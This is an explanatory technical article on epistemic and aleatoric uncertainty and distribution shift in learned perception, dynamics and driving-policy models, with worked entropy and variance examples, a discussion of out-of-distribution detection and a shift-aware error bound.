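# Epistemic uncertainty and distribution shift in learned perception and control models

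## What are epistemic uncertainty and distribution shift?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a learner's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it encounters in use. Either can explain why a model that did well in testing fails later. People who build robots and self-driving cars often treat a high uncertainty score as a sign of unfamiliar conditions, although epistemic uncertainty and distribution shift are defined separately.

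In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained networks to steer and accelerate a car in a photorealistic simulator, then changed features of the scene such as season, weather and time of day. A run succeeded if the car stayed on the road for 200 simulator steps, a little under seven seconds. Going from day to night cut the success rate by about 31% on average. One network did much better, with its success rate falling only from 100% by day to 92.1% at night. It took its visual features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained image-and-language model.

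Nightfall is the same distribution shift for every network trained only on daytime data, but whether a network has learned enough to drive in the dark depends on the network. The two also need different measurements. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), an object detector trained only on daytime images scored 31.8% at night on mean average precision, a measure of how well it finds and labels objects. Adding daytime images that a generative network had repainted as night scenes raised the score to 37.9%. The researchers tested for the shift separately with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two samples of data and ignores the detector's mistakes.

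### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome itself, given the inputs the model receives, so it would remain however much night driving the training data contained. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50% chance, just as they would for the coin. They could look up the word in a dictionary and learn that it means head, but they have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

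Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty precise for supervised learning, in which a learner receives pairs of an input $x$ and an outcome $y$ and picks a predictor from a family of candidates. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome that can remain even for someone who knows the true $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each outcome given the input. They count two further sources of uncertainty as epistemic: the family may not contain a predictor that matches $p(y \mid x)$, and a finite dataset may not identify the best predictor in the family.

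The phrase "given the inputs" matters because two classes that overlap when a model has one feature may separate cleanly when it has a second, removing uncertainty that looked irreducible. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, point out that the extra feature also raises epistemic uncertainty, because the same training points now sit in a larger space with more gaps between them. Adding a thermal camera to a car would plausibly have both effects. A claim that some uncertainty is irreducible therefore holds only for a particular set of sensors and way of posing the problem.

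More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it bears on what the model doesn't know. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) compares two models on two sets of night photographs, scoring how closely the regions they mark out overlap with the true ones (100 is perfect). The model trained on ordinary street scenes scored 11.46 and 19.17, while the one trained on adverse conditions scored 50.56 and 55.84 on the same photographs. A large part of the first model's failure therefore came from a gap in its knowledge, not from darkness hiding the scene. The second model's remaining errors could come from either kind of uncertainty.

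### Splitting a prediction's uncertainty

Putting numbers on the split usually takes several predictions for the same input. One common source is a deep ensemble: several networks trained on the same data from different random starts, whose disagreement engineers read as epistemic uncertainty. (There are other ways to get the several predictions.) Suppose there are $M$ members, member $m$ outputs the distribution $p_m(y \mid x)$, and $\bar p$ is their average. Then

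$$\underbrace{H[\bar p(y \mid x)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m(y \mid x)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $H$ is Shannon entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which for a yes/no label runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (fifty-fifty). The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters $\theta$ that differ between members. It is zero when all members output the same distribution and grows as their distributions diverge. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) traces this use of the formula to work by Yarin Gal and colleagues in 2016 and 2017, which built on much older ideas about choosing informative experiments.

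Take an ensemble of two, asked whether there is a pedestrian ahead. One member gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total is 1 bit. Each member alone has an entropy of $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits, which leaves 0.53 bits for disagreement. Other pairs of predictions divide up differently:

| Probability of "yes" from the two members | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
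|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The pairs 0.9/0.1 and 0.5/0.5 have the same average, so a system that keeps only the averaged probability cannot distinguish disagreement between its members from agreement that the odds are even. The formula can distinguish these cases. But if two learners who know no Swahili each give 0.5 to "head", the formula attributes their full bit of uncertainty to chance, although all of it comes from shared ignorance. When both members give 0.99, the total uncertainty is close to zero whether or not there is a pedestrian, because the calculation does not use the true answer.

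Bickford Smith and colleagues raise a related objection. The epistemic term is meant to measure how much uncertainty would fall if the learner saw unlimited further data. A model trained on finite data can only estimate that amount, and they found that the estimate could be far off even in toy problems where every other step of the calculation was exact. They conclude that a model's uncertainty is distinct from its accuracy, and that only a check against outside data can connect the two. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" under the braces are best read as names for estimates.

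When the outcome is a continuous quantity, such as a speed or a position, variance takes the place of entropy. If member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, then

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m[\mu_m(x)]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose two ensemble members predict a robot's speed after a braking command as 2 and 3 metres per second, each with a variance of 0.04. The aleatoric part is 0.04, the epistemic part is 0.25 (the variance of the two means), and the total is 0.29. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, warns that a network learns its aleatoric estimate from the training data too, so there is no reason to expect that estimate to hold outside that data.

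### Types of distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$ differs between training and use. This distribution factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the common types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Trees look different in the dark, but the correct label is still "tree". *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives a control example, a traffic-signal controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volume changes, the controller receives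 counts unlike those in its training data.

In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, even if the inputs look the same. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone whose actuators slowly wear out, so that the same command in the same state produces a different motion, and a learned model of the drone's movement becomes dangerously wrong. Concept shift also occurs in perception. Valdenegro-Toro notes that the supermarket chain called Jumbo in Chile is a different company from the Jumbo in the Netherlands, so a system that identifies companies from shop signs would need a different answer for the same word in each country. One event can change both the input distribution and $p(y \mid x)$. For example, new traffic patterns may alter the lane counts at a junction and what happens in the few minutes after any given count.

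Label shift means that $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ does not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. Pedestrians look much the same there, but an ambiguous shape at the kerb is more likely to be a pedestrian. The definition suits problems in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. In control, the inputs (state and action) usually cause the label (the outcome), so clean examples of label shift are hard to find.

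Semantic shift is the appearance of classes the model was not trained on. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs (*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2025). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent axes, so a detector can encounter a bicycle that belongs to a new category, appears in unfamiliar lighting, or both. A controller that outputs continuous quantities has no list of classes, so it has no separate case for objects of a new class and receives them only as unfamiliar inputs.

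Papers use these names inconsistently. Tamang and colleagues define concept and semantic shift together as any change in $p(y \mid x)$. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks* defines label shift as a change in $p(y)$ with $p(y \mid x)$ held fixed, but under that condition $p(y)$ can change only if $p(x)$ changes, so this is a form of covariate shift.

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual measure of change in $p(y \mid x)$ has no meaning for inputs that occur in only one of the two distributions. If the training data contain no night images, they don't determine a rule for night images that could stay the same or change. Calling nightfall a covariate shift therefore relies on a belief about the world, that the same rule holds by day and by night. That belief is safe for what counts as a pedestrian,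 but much less safe for how a car brakes on a road that freezes after dark.

Distribution shift concerns whole distributions, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input drawn from a distribution other than the training one. However, Sinha and colleagues say that the field has no agreed definition of OOD, and that people often use the label for any failure to generalise.

### State estimators, dynamics models and policies

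The meanings of $x$ and $y$ depend on the learned component's task. For a state estimator, which turns sensor readings into a description of the world, $x$ is a camera image or a laser scan, and $y$ might be the positions of nearby objects or of the robot itself.

A dynamics model predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) treats wind gusts and wheel slip as aleatoric, and sparse data on some states and actions as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Its method also assumes that ice is equally slippery on every map, which in effect rules out concept shift. Without such an assumption, it is hard to tell whether a bad prediction comes from incomplete learning or from a change in some hidden condition, a difficulty that *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under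 Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes as unresolved. Some dynamics models work directly on a few measured quantities such as joint angles. Others, the subject of *Biased Dreams* (2026), compress camera images into learned features and predict how those features will change, so the state itself is learned.

A policy maps observations to actions. Mallak and Maalouf's driving networks are policies that take a camera frame as input and output a steering angle and throttle setting. When a policy learns by copying recorded driving, $y$ is the driver's action. Two sensible drivers may pass the same obstacle on opposite sides, and this variation in $y$ is aleatoric uncertainty even though nothing on the road is random. A policy's actions also affect what it observes next, so a small steering error can lead to camera views that were missing from its training data.

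Sinha and colleagues contrast a drone that runs separate modules in sequence for perception, prediction, planning and control with a household robot arm that uses a single policy to map observations to actions. Nightfall is a covariate shift for the drone's vision model, but may not be a shift for its model of how the propellers move the aircraft. It therefore makes little sense to say that a robot has met a shift without specifying which component's inputs and outcomes we mean.

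### A relation between distributions and a property of a learner

Once $x$ and $y$ are defined, distribution shift is a relation between two distributions. For example, one could study how the inputs differ between a set of day images and a set of night images without training a predictor. Epistemic uncertainty describes a particular learner, given its data and assumptions, so replacing the learner can change the uncertainty even if both distributions stay the same.

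Mallak and Maalouf's results fit this, although success at driving is only indirect evidence of what a network has learned. They trained several networks only on drives along rural roads on dry summer days. In test conditions that differed from these in a single factor, a convolutional network succeeded 40.9% of the time on average, a vision transformer (a newer kind of image network) 63.3%, and the transformer with BLIP-2 features 89.0%. You also can't infer one network's weaknesses from how damaging each shift is on average. Night and city streets were about equally damaging across the networks, at roughly 31% each, but the BLIP-2 network succeeded 92.1% of the time at night and only 60.6% on city streets by day.

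Sinha and colleagues therefore use separate terms: "distributional shift" for changes in the data, and "functional uncertainty" for where a given model's predictions can be trusted. Fakour and colleagues report that some researchers recognise a third category, distributional uncertainty, for uncertainty caused by a mismatch between training and test distributions, but they classify it as uncertainty in the data. Shift and uncertainty are different types of thing, but that does not settle how to classify them, because a learner could still be ignorant of how two distributions are related.

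## Is distribution shift a kind of epistemic uncertainty?

People who consider distribution shift a kind of epistemic uncertainty usually argue that more data could reduce it. A detector that fails at night because it was trained without night images would fail less often if it had been trained with them, and uncertainty that more data could reduce is epistemic by definition. Kush Varshney's textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) has a section headed "Distribution shift is a form of epistemic uncertainty". In a 2019 article for the magazine *XRDS*, Varshney preferred to address dataset shift by training on data that match the conditions of use.

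Valdenegro-Toro similarly argues that epistemic uncertainty should be higher for inputs that fall into gaps in the training set, such as breeds missing from a set of cats and dogs. It should be close to zero inside the training set and high outside it, so Valdenegro-Toro treats accurate epistemic uncertainty as a requirement for detecting OOD inputs. In the same lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro acknowledges that some OOD inputs get very low uncertainty in practice, and attributes this mostly to approximation errors and poor assumptions in the detection methods.

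This argument confuses the error a model makes with the uncertainty it reports. Training on night images may well reduce the error, but a model trained without them won't necessarily report high uncertainty at night, because its training never constrained what it does there. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, distinguish the two. They classify shift as epistemic because it concerns whether the training data are informative about the case at hand. But they add that more data from the original domain won't reduce it, and that whether an uncertainty estimate rises after a shift depends on the method.

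Broader training data don't always help either. Suppose a model that learned to identify companies from Chilean shop signs is also trained on Dutch signs before being deployed in the Netherlands. "Jumbo" will then have two correct answers, because it is a different company in each country. Unless the country is an input, even a perfect model would have to split its probability between the two, so the extra data would replace a confident error with aleatoric uncertainty. An engineer could avoid this by training only on Dutch signs or by making the country an input.

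### Unknown classes and the choice of labels

In the blog post *Distributional Uncertainty*, Williams applies the same reducibility test and finds that the answer depends on how the modeller defines the model. A classifier with three labels can't correctly label an image that belongs to none of them, however large the network is and however many images of the three classes it trains on, so Williams regards the uncertainty as aleatoric. If the modeller adds a fourth label, "undefined", and supplies training examples for it, the error becomes reducible and the uncertainty becomes epistemic. Modelling every possible class would have the same effect. Williams suggests doing this with a system like CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions and so has no fixed list of labels.

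This view is appealing partly because it can reduce computation. Estimating epistemic uncertainty often means running many versions of a network on each input, whereas a network can learn to output an aleatoric estimate in a single pass. If unknown classes count as aleatoric, an engineer can train a network on examples of them and then detect similar ones with little computation.

However, irreducible error is not the same as aleatoric uncertainty. When a classifier of cats and dogs receives a fox, someone who knew the true $p(y \mid x)$ over all animals would be certain of the answer, so the outcome isn't random. The problem is that the classifier has no label for foxes, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman count a family of predictors that excludes the truth as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues give Williams some support, because they define aleatoric uncertainty relative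 to a class of models. On their account, a die roll is random only for models that ignore the die's exact motion. But they still mean randomness in the process that generates the data, and the fox's species isn't random in that sense.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the "undefined" label helps only if its training examples represent the unknowns that turn up later. A self-driving car may meet a different kind of unknown each time. Williams's argument also applies only to semantic shift. A pedestrian at night still has a label on the list, so by the same test the model's uncertainty about the pedestrian is epistemic.

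### Distributional uncertainty as a third kind

In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) treat uncertainty caused by a mismatch between training and test data as a separate category, distributional uncertainty. They acknowledge that the Bayesian framework includes it in epistemic uncertainty, which they call "model uncertainty". They describe aleatoric uncertainty, or "data uncertainty", as a known unknown because a network can confidently predict that two classes overlap at some input. Distributional uncertainty is an unknown unknown because the input is so unfamiliar that the network has no basis for estimating the class probabilities.

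A prediction for three classes is a list $\mu$ of three probabilities. The Prior Network that Malinin and Gales propose outputs a distribution over such lists instead of a single list. For a familiar, clear input, this distribution should pile up near a list such as (1, 0, 0). For a familiar but ambiguous input it should pile up near (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and for an unfamiliar input it should spread evenly over all possible lists. They write the prediction as

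$$P(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \iint \underbrace{p(y \mid \mu)}_{\text{data}}\;\underbrace{p(\mu \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\;\underbrace{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}_{\text{model}}\; d\mu\, d\theta$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\theta$ the network's weights. Reading from the right, the training data leave some doubt about the weights. Any given weights leave some doubt about which list of probabilities applies to this input, and any given list leaves the class itself to chance.

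The network describes its distribution over lists with a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class. The expected probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters, and a larger $\alpha_0$ means a more concentrated distribution. The entropy formula for ensembles carries over, with lists drawn from the Dirichlet taking the place of ensemble members:

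| Dirichlet parameters | Expected probabilities | Total (bits) | Data (bits) | Distributional (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98, 1, 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 100, 100, 100 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
| 1, 1, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 1.20 | 0.38 |

The expected probabilities, which are all an ordinary classifier outputs, are the same for the parameters (100, 100, 100) and (1, 1, 1). Ordinary training doesn't separate the two either, because its loss depends only on the expected probabilities and leaves $\alpha_0$ free. Malinin and Gales therefore train the network to output a sharp Dirichlet on in-distribution examples and the flat one, (1, 1, 1), on OOD examples. Nobody has samples from the true OOD distribution, so they suggest generating points at the edge of the training data or using a different dataset. A flat output is therefore a learned response to inputs that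 resemble these substitutes.

Distributional and model uncertainty are less distinct than the equation suggests. Malinin and Gales measure distributional uncertainty as the mutual information between $y$ and $\mu$, and model uncertainty as the mutual information between $y$ and $\theta$. They say the two behave in the same way. They also fix $\theta$ at a single value to keep the calculation manageable, which removes model uncertainty, so a network built this way separates only two kinds of uncertainty instead of three. They want a separate category mainly because different causes call for different responses, and high distributional uncertainty is a reason to collect data from the new distribution. That is a good reason to separate it from class overlap, which more data won't reduce, but a weaker reason to separate it from epistemic uncertainty, which also calls for more data. The separate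 category does still help identify where that data should come from.

In one of their tests, OOD detection depended heavily on the choice of measure. They trained networks on handwritten digits, used characters from other alphabets as OOD inputs, and scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random OOD input above a random in-distribution one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When they added strong noise that made the digits hard to tell apart, the AUROC for the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction fell from 0.988 to 0.584. The Prior Network's differential entropy, which measures how evenly the Dirichlet spreads, stayed at 0.998. Its mutual information, which they had also labelled distributional uncertainty, scored 0.223, far worse than guessing.

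### The label and the input's origin

Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, about which label to give an input, from OOD uncertainty, about which distribution the input came from. A classifier's uncertainty is the first kind, while OOD detection concerns the second. They see no reason for one to track the other, as the other positions assume it does. A network trained to separate cars from trucks may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog has the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

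Bayes' rule makes the difference plain. The odds that an input $x$ is out of distribution (OOD) rather than in distribution (ID) are

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})}$$

and the label $y$ appears nowhere in them. Uncertainty about origin can itself be aleatoric. A photograph taken at dusk might be equally likely to come from a set of day images or a set of night images, and someone who knew both distributions exactly would still have to guess, even if the pedestrian in the picture were perfectly clear.

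Li and colleagues also have an argument against epistemic uncertainty in particular. As a Bayesian model receives unlimited in-distribution data, its uncertainty about its parameters shrinks to zero, and its epistemic uncertainty shrinks with it. If low epistemic uncertainty meant that an input was in distribution, no input would then be OOD, which is absurd. They conclude that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not solve OOD detection.

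The argument is sound for models whose parameters the training data can fully determine, but epistemic uncertainty doesn't vanish outside the training data for every model. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the model must be a straight line. Enough data will fix the line everywhere, including at $x = 5$, so the model will have no epistemic uncertainty there even if the true curve bends at 2. If the model can instead be any smooth curve, many values at $x = 5$ remain possible, however many points it sees between 0 and 1. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* similarly notes that even a well-specified model with exact updating needs data spread densely over the whole input space before its final predictions stop depending on where the data came from. Whether epistemic uncertainty vanishes outside the training data therefore depends on the learner's assumptions.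 Li and colleagues are still right to distinguish epistemic uncertainty from distribution shift, because if the truth is a straight line, a learner can be justifiably certain about an input that is plainly out of distribution.

Engineers design image networks, and choose the variations they add to training images, so that predictions stay the same when an object moves across the frame or the picture gets noisier. Li and colleagues observe that the better this works, the harder it is to detect such a change from the network's predictions.

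### Shift as one source of error among several

All four positions leave room for a more modest claim, that shift is one of several reasons why a prediction may be far from the truth. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, list five sources of epistemic uncertainty. They call a source epistemic if more data, a better-specified model or a different learning algorithm could reduce it, which is broader than asking for more data alone. In the table, the example is a learned model that predicts a car's braking distance from its speed:

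| Source | What it is | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The best predictor in the model family still differs from the truth | The model is a straight line, but braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed | A richer model family |
| Estimation bias | Training pulls predictions, on average, away from the best in the family | A penalty on complex curves flattens the rise at high speed | A weaker penalty, usually with more data |
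| Data uncertainty | Another sample of the same size would have given a different predictor | The recordings contain few stops from high speed | More recordings |
| Procedural uncertainty | Another training run on the same data would have given a different predictor | Two random starts produce different curves | Averaging several runs |
| Distributional uncertainty | The training and test distributions differ | The brakes wear out | Data from worn brakes |

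Procedural uncertainty can persist even with infinite data, so more data cannot remove every kind of epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues use "data uncertainty" to mean the epistemic uncertainty that comes from the random draw of training data, whereas Malinin and Gales use it to mean aleatoric uncertainty.

Haußmann and colleagues give a similar list, with a measure for each source. They measure shift by $d(p, \tilde p)$, a distance between $p(y \mid x)$ in training and $\tilde p(y \mid x)$ in use. Their description also mentions inputs outside the training data, but the measure compares only these two conditional distributions. It is positive for the worn brakes and zero for any pure covariate shift, such as when a car brakes as before but drives faster than it ever did in the recordings.

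### An error bound with a term for shift

Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2026), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, turn such a list into a bound on how wrong a learner can be. Their learner trains on several related tasks, such as predicting patients' outcomes at several hospitals, and then faces a new task that may come from a different population of tasks. They define its epistemic error as the total variation distance between its prediction $\hat P$ and the true distribution $Q^t$ in the new task, that is, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any event $A$:

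$$e = d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat P, Q^t) = \sup_A \left|\hat P(A) - Q^t(A)\right|$$

Chance doesn't count as error. A learner that gives a fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads has zero error, however often it guesses single tosses wrong.

Take a dynamics model that predicts whether a delivery robot will stop within a metre of a braking command. It gives a probability of 0.90, while the true figure at a new site is 0.65, so the error is 0.25. Sloman and colleagues get from one number to the other by way of three intermediate points:

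- The best prediction that the model family allows for the training sites is 0.88. The distance from 0.90 to 0.88 is the lack of convergence, $\mathcal{C} = 0.02$, which comes from scarce data or incomplete training.
- The true average over the training sites is 0.85. The distance from 0.88 to 0.85 is the approximation bias, $\mathcal{B} = 0.03$, which comes from restrictions on the model.
- The true average over the new population of sites is 0.70. The distance from 0.85 to 0.70 is the extent of distribution shift, $\mathcal{D} = 0.15$.

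The last step, from 0.70 to 0.65, is the difference between this site and the average new site. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from start to finish can't exceed the sum of the steps. The sizes of $\mathcal{B}$, $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{D}$ are fixed once the learner has finished training, but the last step varies from site to site. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the variance, across the new sites, of the probability of an event, taking whichever event has the largest variance. Then for any margin $\alpha > 0$,

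$$\Pr\left(e \ge \alpha + \mathcal{B} + \mathcal{C} + \mathcal{D}\right) \le \frac{\mathcal{V}}{\alpha^2}$$

If the probability of stopping varies between new sites with a standard deviation of 0.05, then $\mathcal{V} = 0.0025$. With a margin of 0.2, the chance that the error at a new site reaches 0.40 is at most about 6%.

The bound can be loose, because steps in opposite directions cancel. If the model had predicted 0.75, it would have fit the training sites worse and $\mathcal{C}$ would have risen to 0.13, but its prediction would have been only 0.05 from the new average. Sloman and colleagues link this looseness to negative transfer, in which learning more from the training data makes predictions on the new task worse. In their test on a small dataset of flower measurements, the rate at which the error exceeded the bound was almost never higher than the theory allows, and was often much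 lower.

Keeping the terms separate helps with practical choices. A hospital that trains on plentiful records from elsewhere, rather than on its own few patients, lowers $\mathcal{C}$ but raises $\mathcal{D}$. A deeper network lowers $\mathcal{B}$ but may need more data to bring $\mathcal{C}$ down. No one can calculate these quantities from the training data alone, since $\mathcal{D}$ depends on outcomes in the new population, but samples from that population allow a rough estimate of the shift, often after the fact.

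#### Why covariate shift gives a shift term of zero

Sloman and colleagues compare distributions of the outcome given the input. Covariate shift leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged by definition, so they set $\mathcal{D} = 0$ for it, even though a model may fail badly. To see where the error has gone, apply the triangle inequality at one input $x$, such as a photograph of a pedestrian in the dark:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid x),\, p_{\text{use}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \mathcal{C}(x) + \mathcal{B}(x) + \underbrace{d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\cdot \mid x),\, p_{\text{use}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)}_{=\,0}$$

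The whole error must now come from $\mathcal{C}(x)$ or $\mathcal{B}(x)$. Either the training data had too few night images to identify the best predictor in the model's family, or the predictor that fits the training data best performs poorly at night. Both terms have to be measured at the night image, because their averages over daytime images could be tiny, and a bound built from those averages would not be useful at night.

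The zero also depends on which distributions $\mathcal{D}$ compares. If $\mathcal{D}$ were the distance between joint distributions of inputs and outcomes, then under covariate shift it would equal the distance between the two input distributions. If no image could come from both day and night, that distance would be 1. The same change from day to night can therefore give 0 under one definition and 1 under the other, and neither value measures how well a given network will perform at night.

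Sloman and colleagues' second definition of shift does depend on the learner. It is the distance from the family's best predictor to the new average, minus $\mathcal{B}$. In the robot example this is 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15, the same as before. But if the family's best predictor had given 0.82 instead of 0.88, $\mathcal{B}$ would still be 0.03 and the learner's shift would be 0.09. The learner's shift can be negative when the family's built-in assumptions suit the new conditions better than the old ones.

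### What the disagreement is about

If epistemic uncertainty means a learner's lack of knowledge, distribution shift is one way a learner can come to need knowledge it doesn't have, not a kind of epistemic uncertainty. Much of the dispute over terminology arises because people don't specify who could supply that knowledge. Varshney assumes an engineer who can collect data from the new conditions, while Williams's aleatoric case assumes an engineer who can't change the list of labels.

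Bickford Smith and colleagues show that "reducible" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies a loss function, a learning method and a plan for collecting data. Let $h[p_n(z)]$ be the uncertainty in a prediction about $z$ after $n$ training examples, measured as the loss that the model itself expects. The reducible part is

$$h[p_n(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[h[p_\infty(z)]\big]$$

where $p_\infty$ is the prediction after unlimited further data and $\pi$ is the plan for collecting them. If the plan is to record more daytime drives, a flexible model's uncertainty about night scenes may be irreducible. If the plan includes night drives, the same uncertainty is largely reducible, though neither the model nor the shift has changed.

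Training on new data can also increase a model's predictive uncertainty, which is a problem for the argument from reducibility. Suppose a daytime detector gives a probability of 0.99 that a dark, grainy patch contains no pedestrian, when the true probability for such patches is 0.70. Training on night images corrects the prediction to 0.70. The epistemic error, as Sloman and colleagues define it, falls from 0.29 to zero, while the entropy of the prediction rises from 0.08 to 0.88 bits. The error was entirely reducible, but the original model had almost no uncertainty to reduce, so a monitor based on entropy would have given no warning.

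Some of the disagreement is about whether a term names a quantity or a cause. Malinin and Gales use "distributional uncertainty" for a quantity, the spread of a network's output. Jiménez and colleagues use it for a cause, the mismatch between distributions. In a companion post, *Distributional Shift and Distributional Uncertainty*, Williams uses it for the source of the extra test error that a shift produces. Definitions of "epistemic uncertainty" also vary. Bickford Smith and colleagues found papers that define it by the density of the training data, by information and by variance. Under a density-based definition, an input unlike the training data has high epistemic uncertainty whatever the model predicts for it. Under the other two, it has high epistemic uncertainty only if the plausible versions of the model disagree about it. Kendall and Gal (2017) claim that epistemic uncertainty increases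 for inputs outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not, which Bickford Smith and colleagues single out as misleading. They recommend dropping the division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and naming the quantity in use, because two terms can't cover a model's uncertainty, its accuracy and the spread of the data.

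## Can one occur without the other?

Epistemic uncertainty can be high without any distribution shift, and a shift can leave it low. A model with a single unknown number is enough to produce both cases. Suppose an engineer wants to predict how a wheeled robot's speed changes, $y$, after a motor command $x$, and assumes

$$y = ax + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

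The noise $\varepsilon$ is aleatoric. The robot's response $a$ is unknown, and the last expression is its prior, the distribution describing beliefs about $a$ before any data arrive. The engineer records $n$ commands, each either +1 (forwards) or −1 (backwards).

Precision, which is one divided by variance, adds up under Bayes' rule in this model. The prior has a precision of 1, and an observation at input $x_i$ contributes $x_i^2$, which is 1 for every training command. After $n$ observations, the variance of $a$ is therefore $1/(1+n)$, and the epistemic variance of the prediction $ax$ is

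$$\mathrm{Var}[ax \mid \mathcal{D}] = \frac{x^2}{1+n}$$

The table compares the square root of this variance with the typical error in the predicted response, leaving out the noise:

| Case | Observations $n$ | Command $x$ | Epistemic standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty without shift | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty and shift | 99 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift with little uncertainty | 9,999 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
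| Shift with no uncertainty | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept shift (the slope rises by 1) | 99 | 1 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| A term missing from the model | 9,999 | 10 | 0.1 | about 9.9 |

A command of 10 is as unfamiliar after 9,999 observations as after 99, because none of the extra observations were near it. They still cut the standard deviation at 10 from 1 to 0.1. This confidence is justified if the true relation is a straight line through zero.

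A standard deviation of 0.5 alone therefore doesn't show whether an input is shifted. It is 0.5 at the familiar command 1 after three observations, and also at the unfamiliar command 10 after 399. Comparing inputs within one model works better. After 9,999 observations, the standard deviation is 0.01 at the training commands and 0.1 at a command of 10, and this tenfold ratio stays the same however much data the engineer collects. But the standard deviation is zero at a command of 0, which also never occurs in training, so a detector that ranked inputs by uncertainty would treat 0 as more familiar than the training commands.

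In the concept shift case, a motor fault raises the true slope by 1, so the prediction at $x=1$ is off by about ten standard deviations. The variance formula doesn't contain $y$, so no outcome can raise the variance. If the engineer keeps the same model and adds 100 observations from after the fault, the estimated slope ends up about halfway between the old and new values, leaving an error of about 0.5, while the standard deviation falls to 0.07. Representing the fault as uncertainty would require a model whose slope can change over time.

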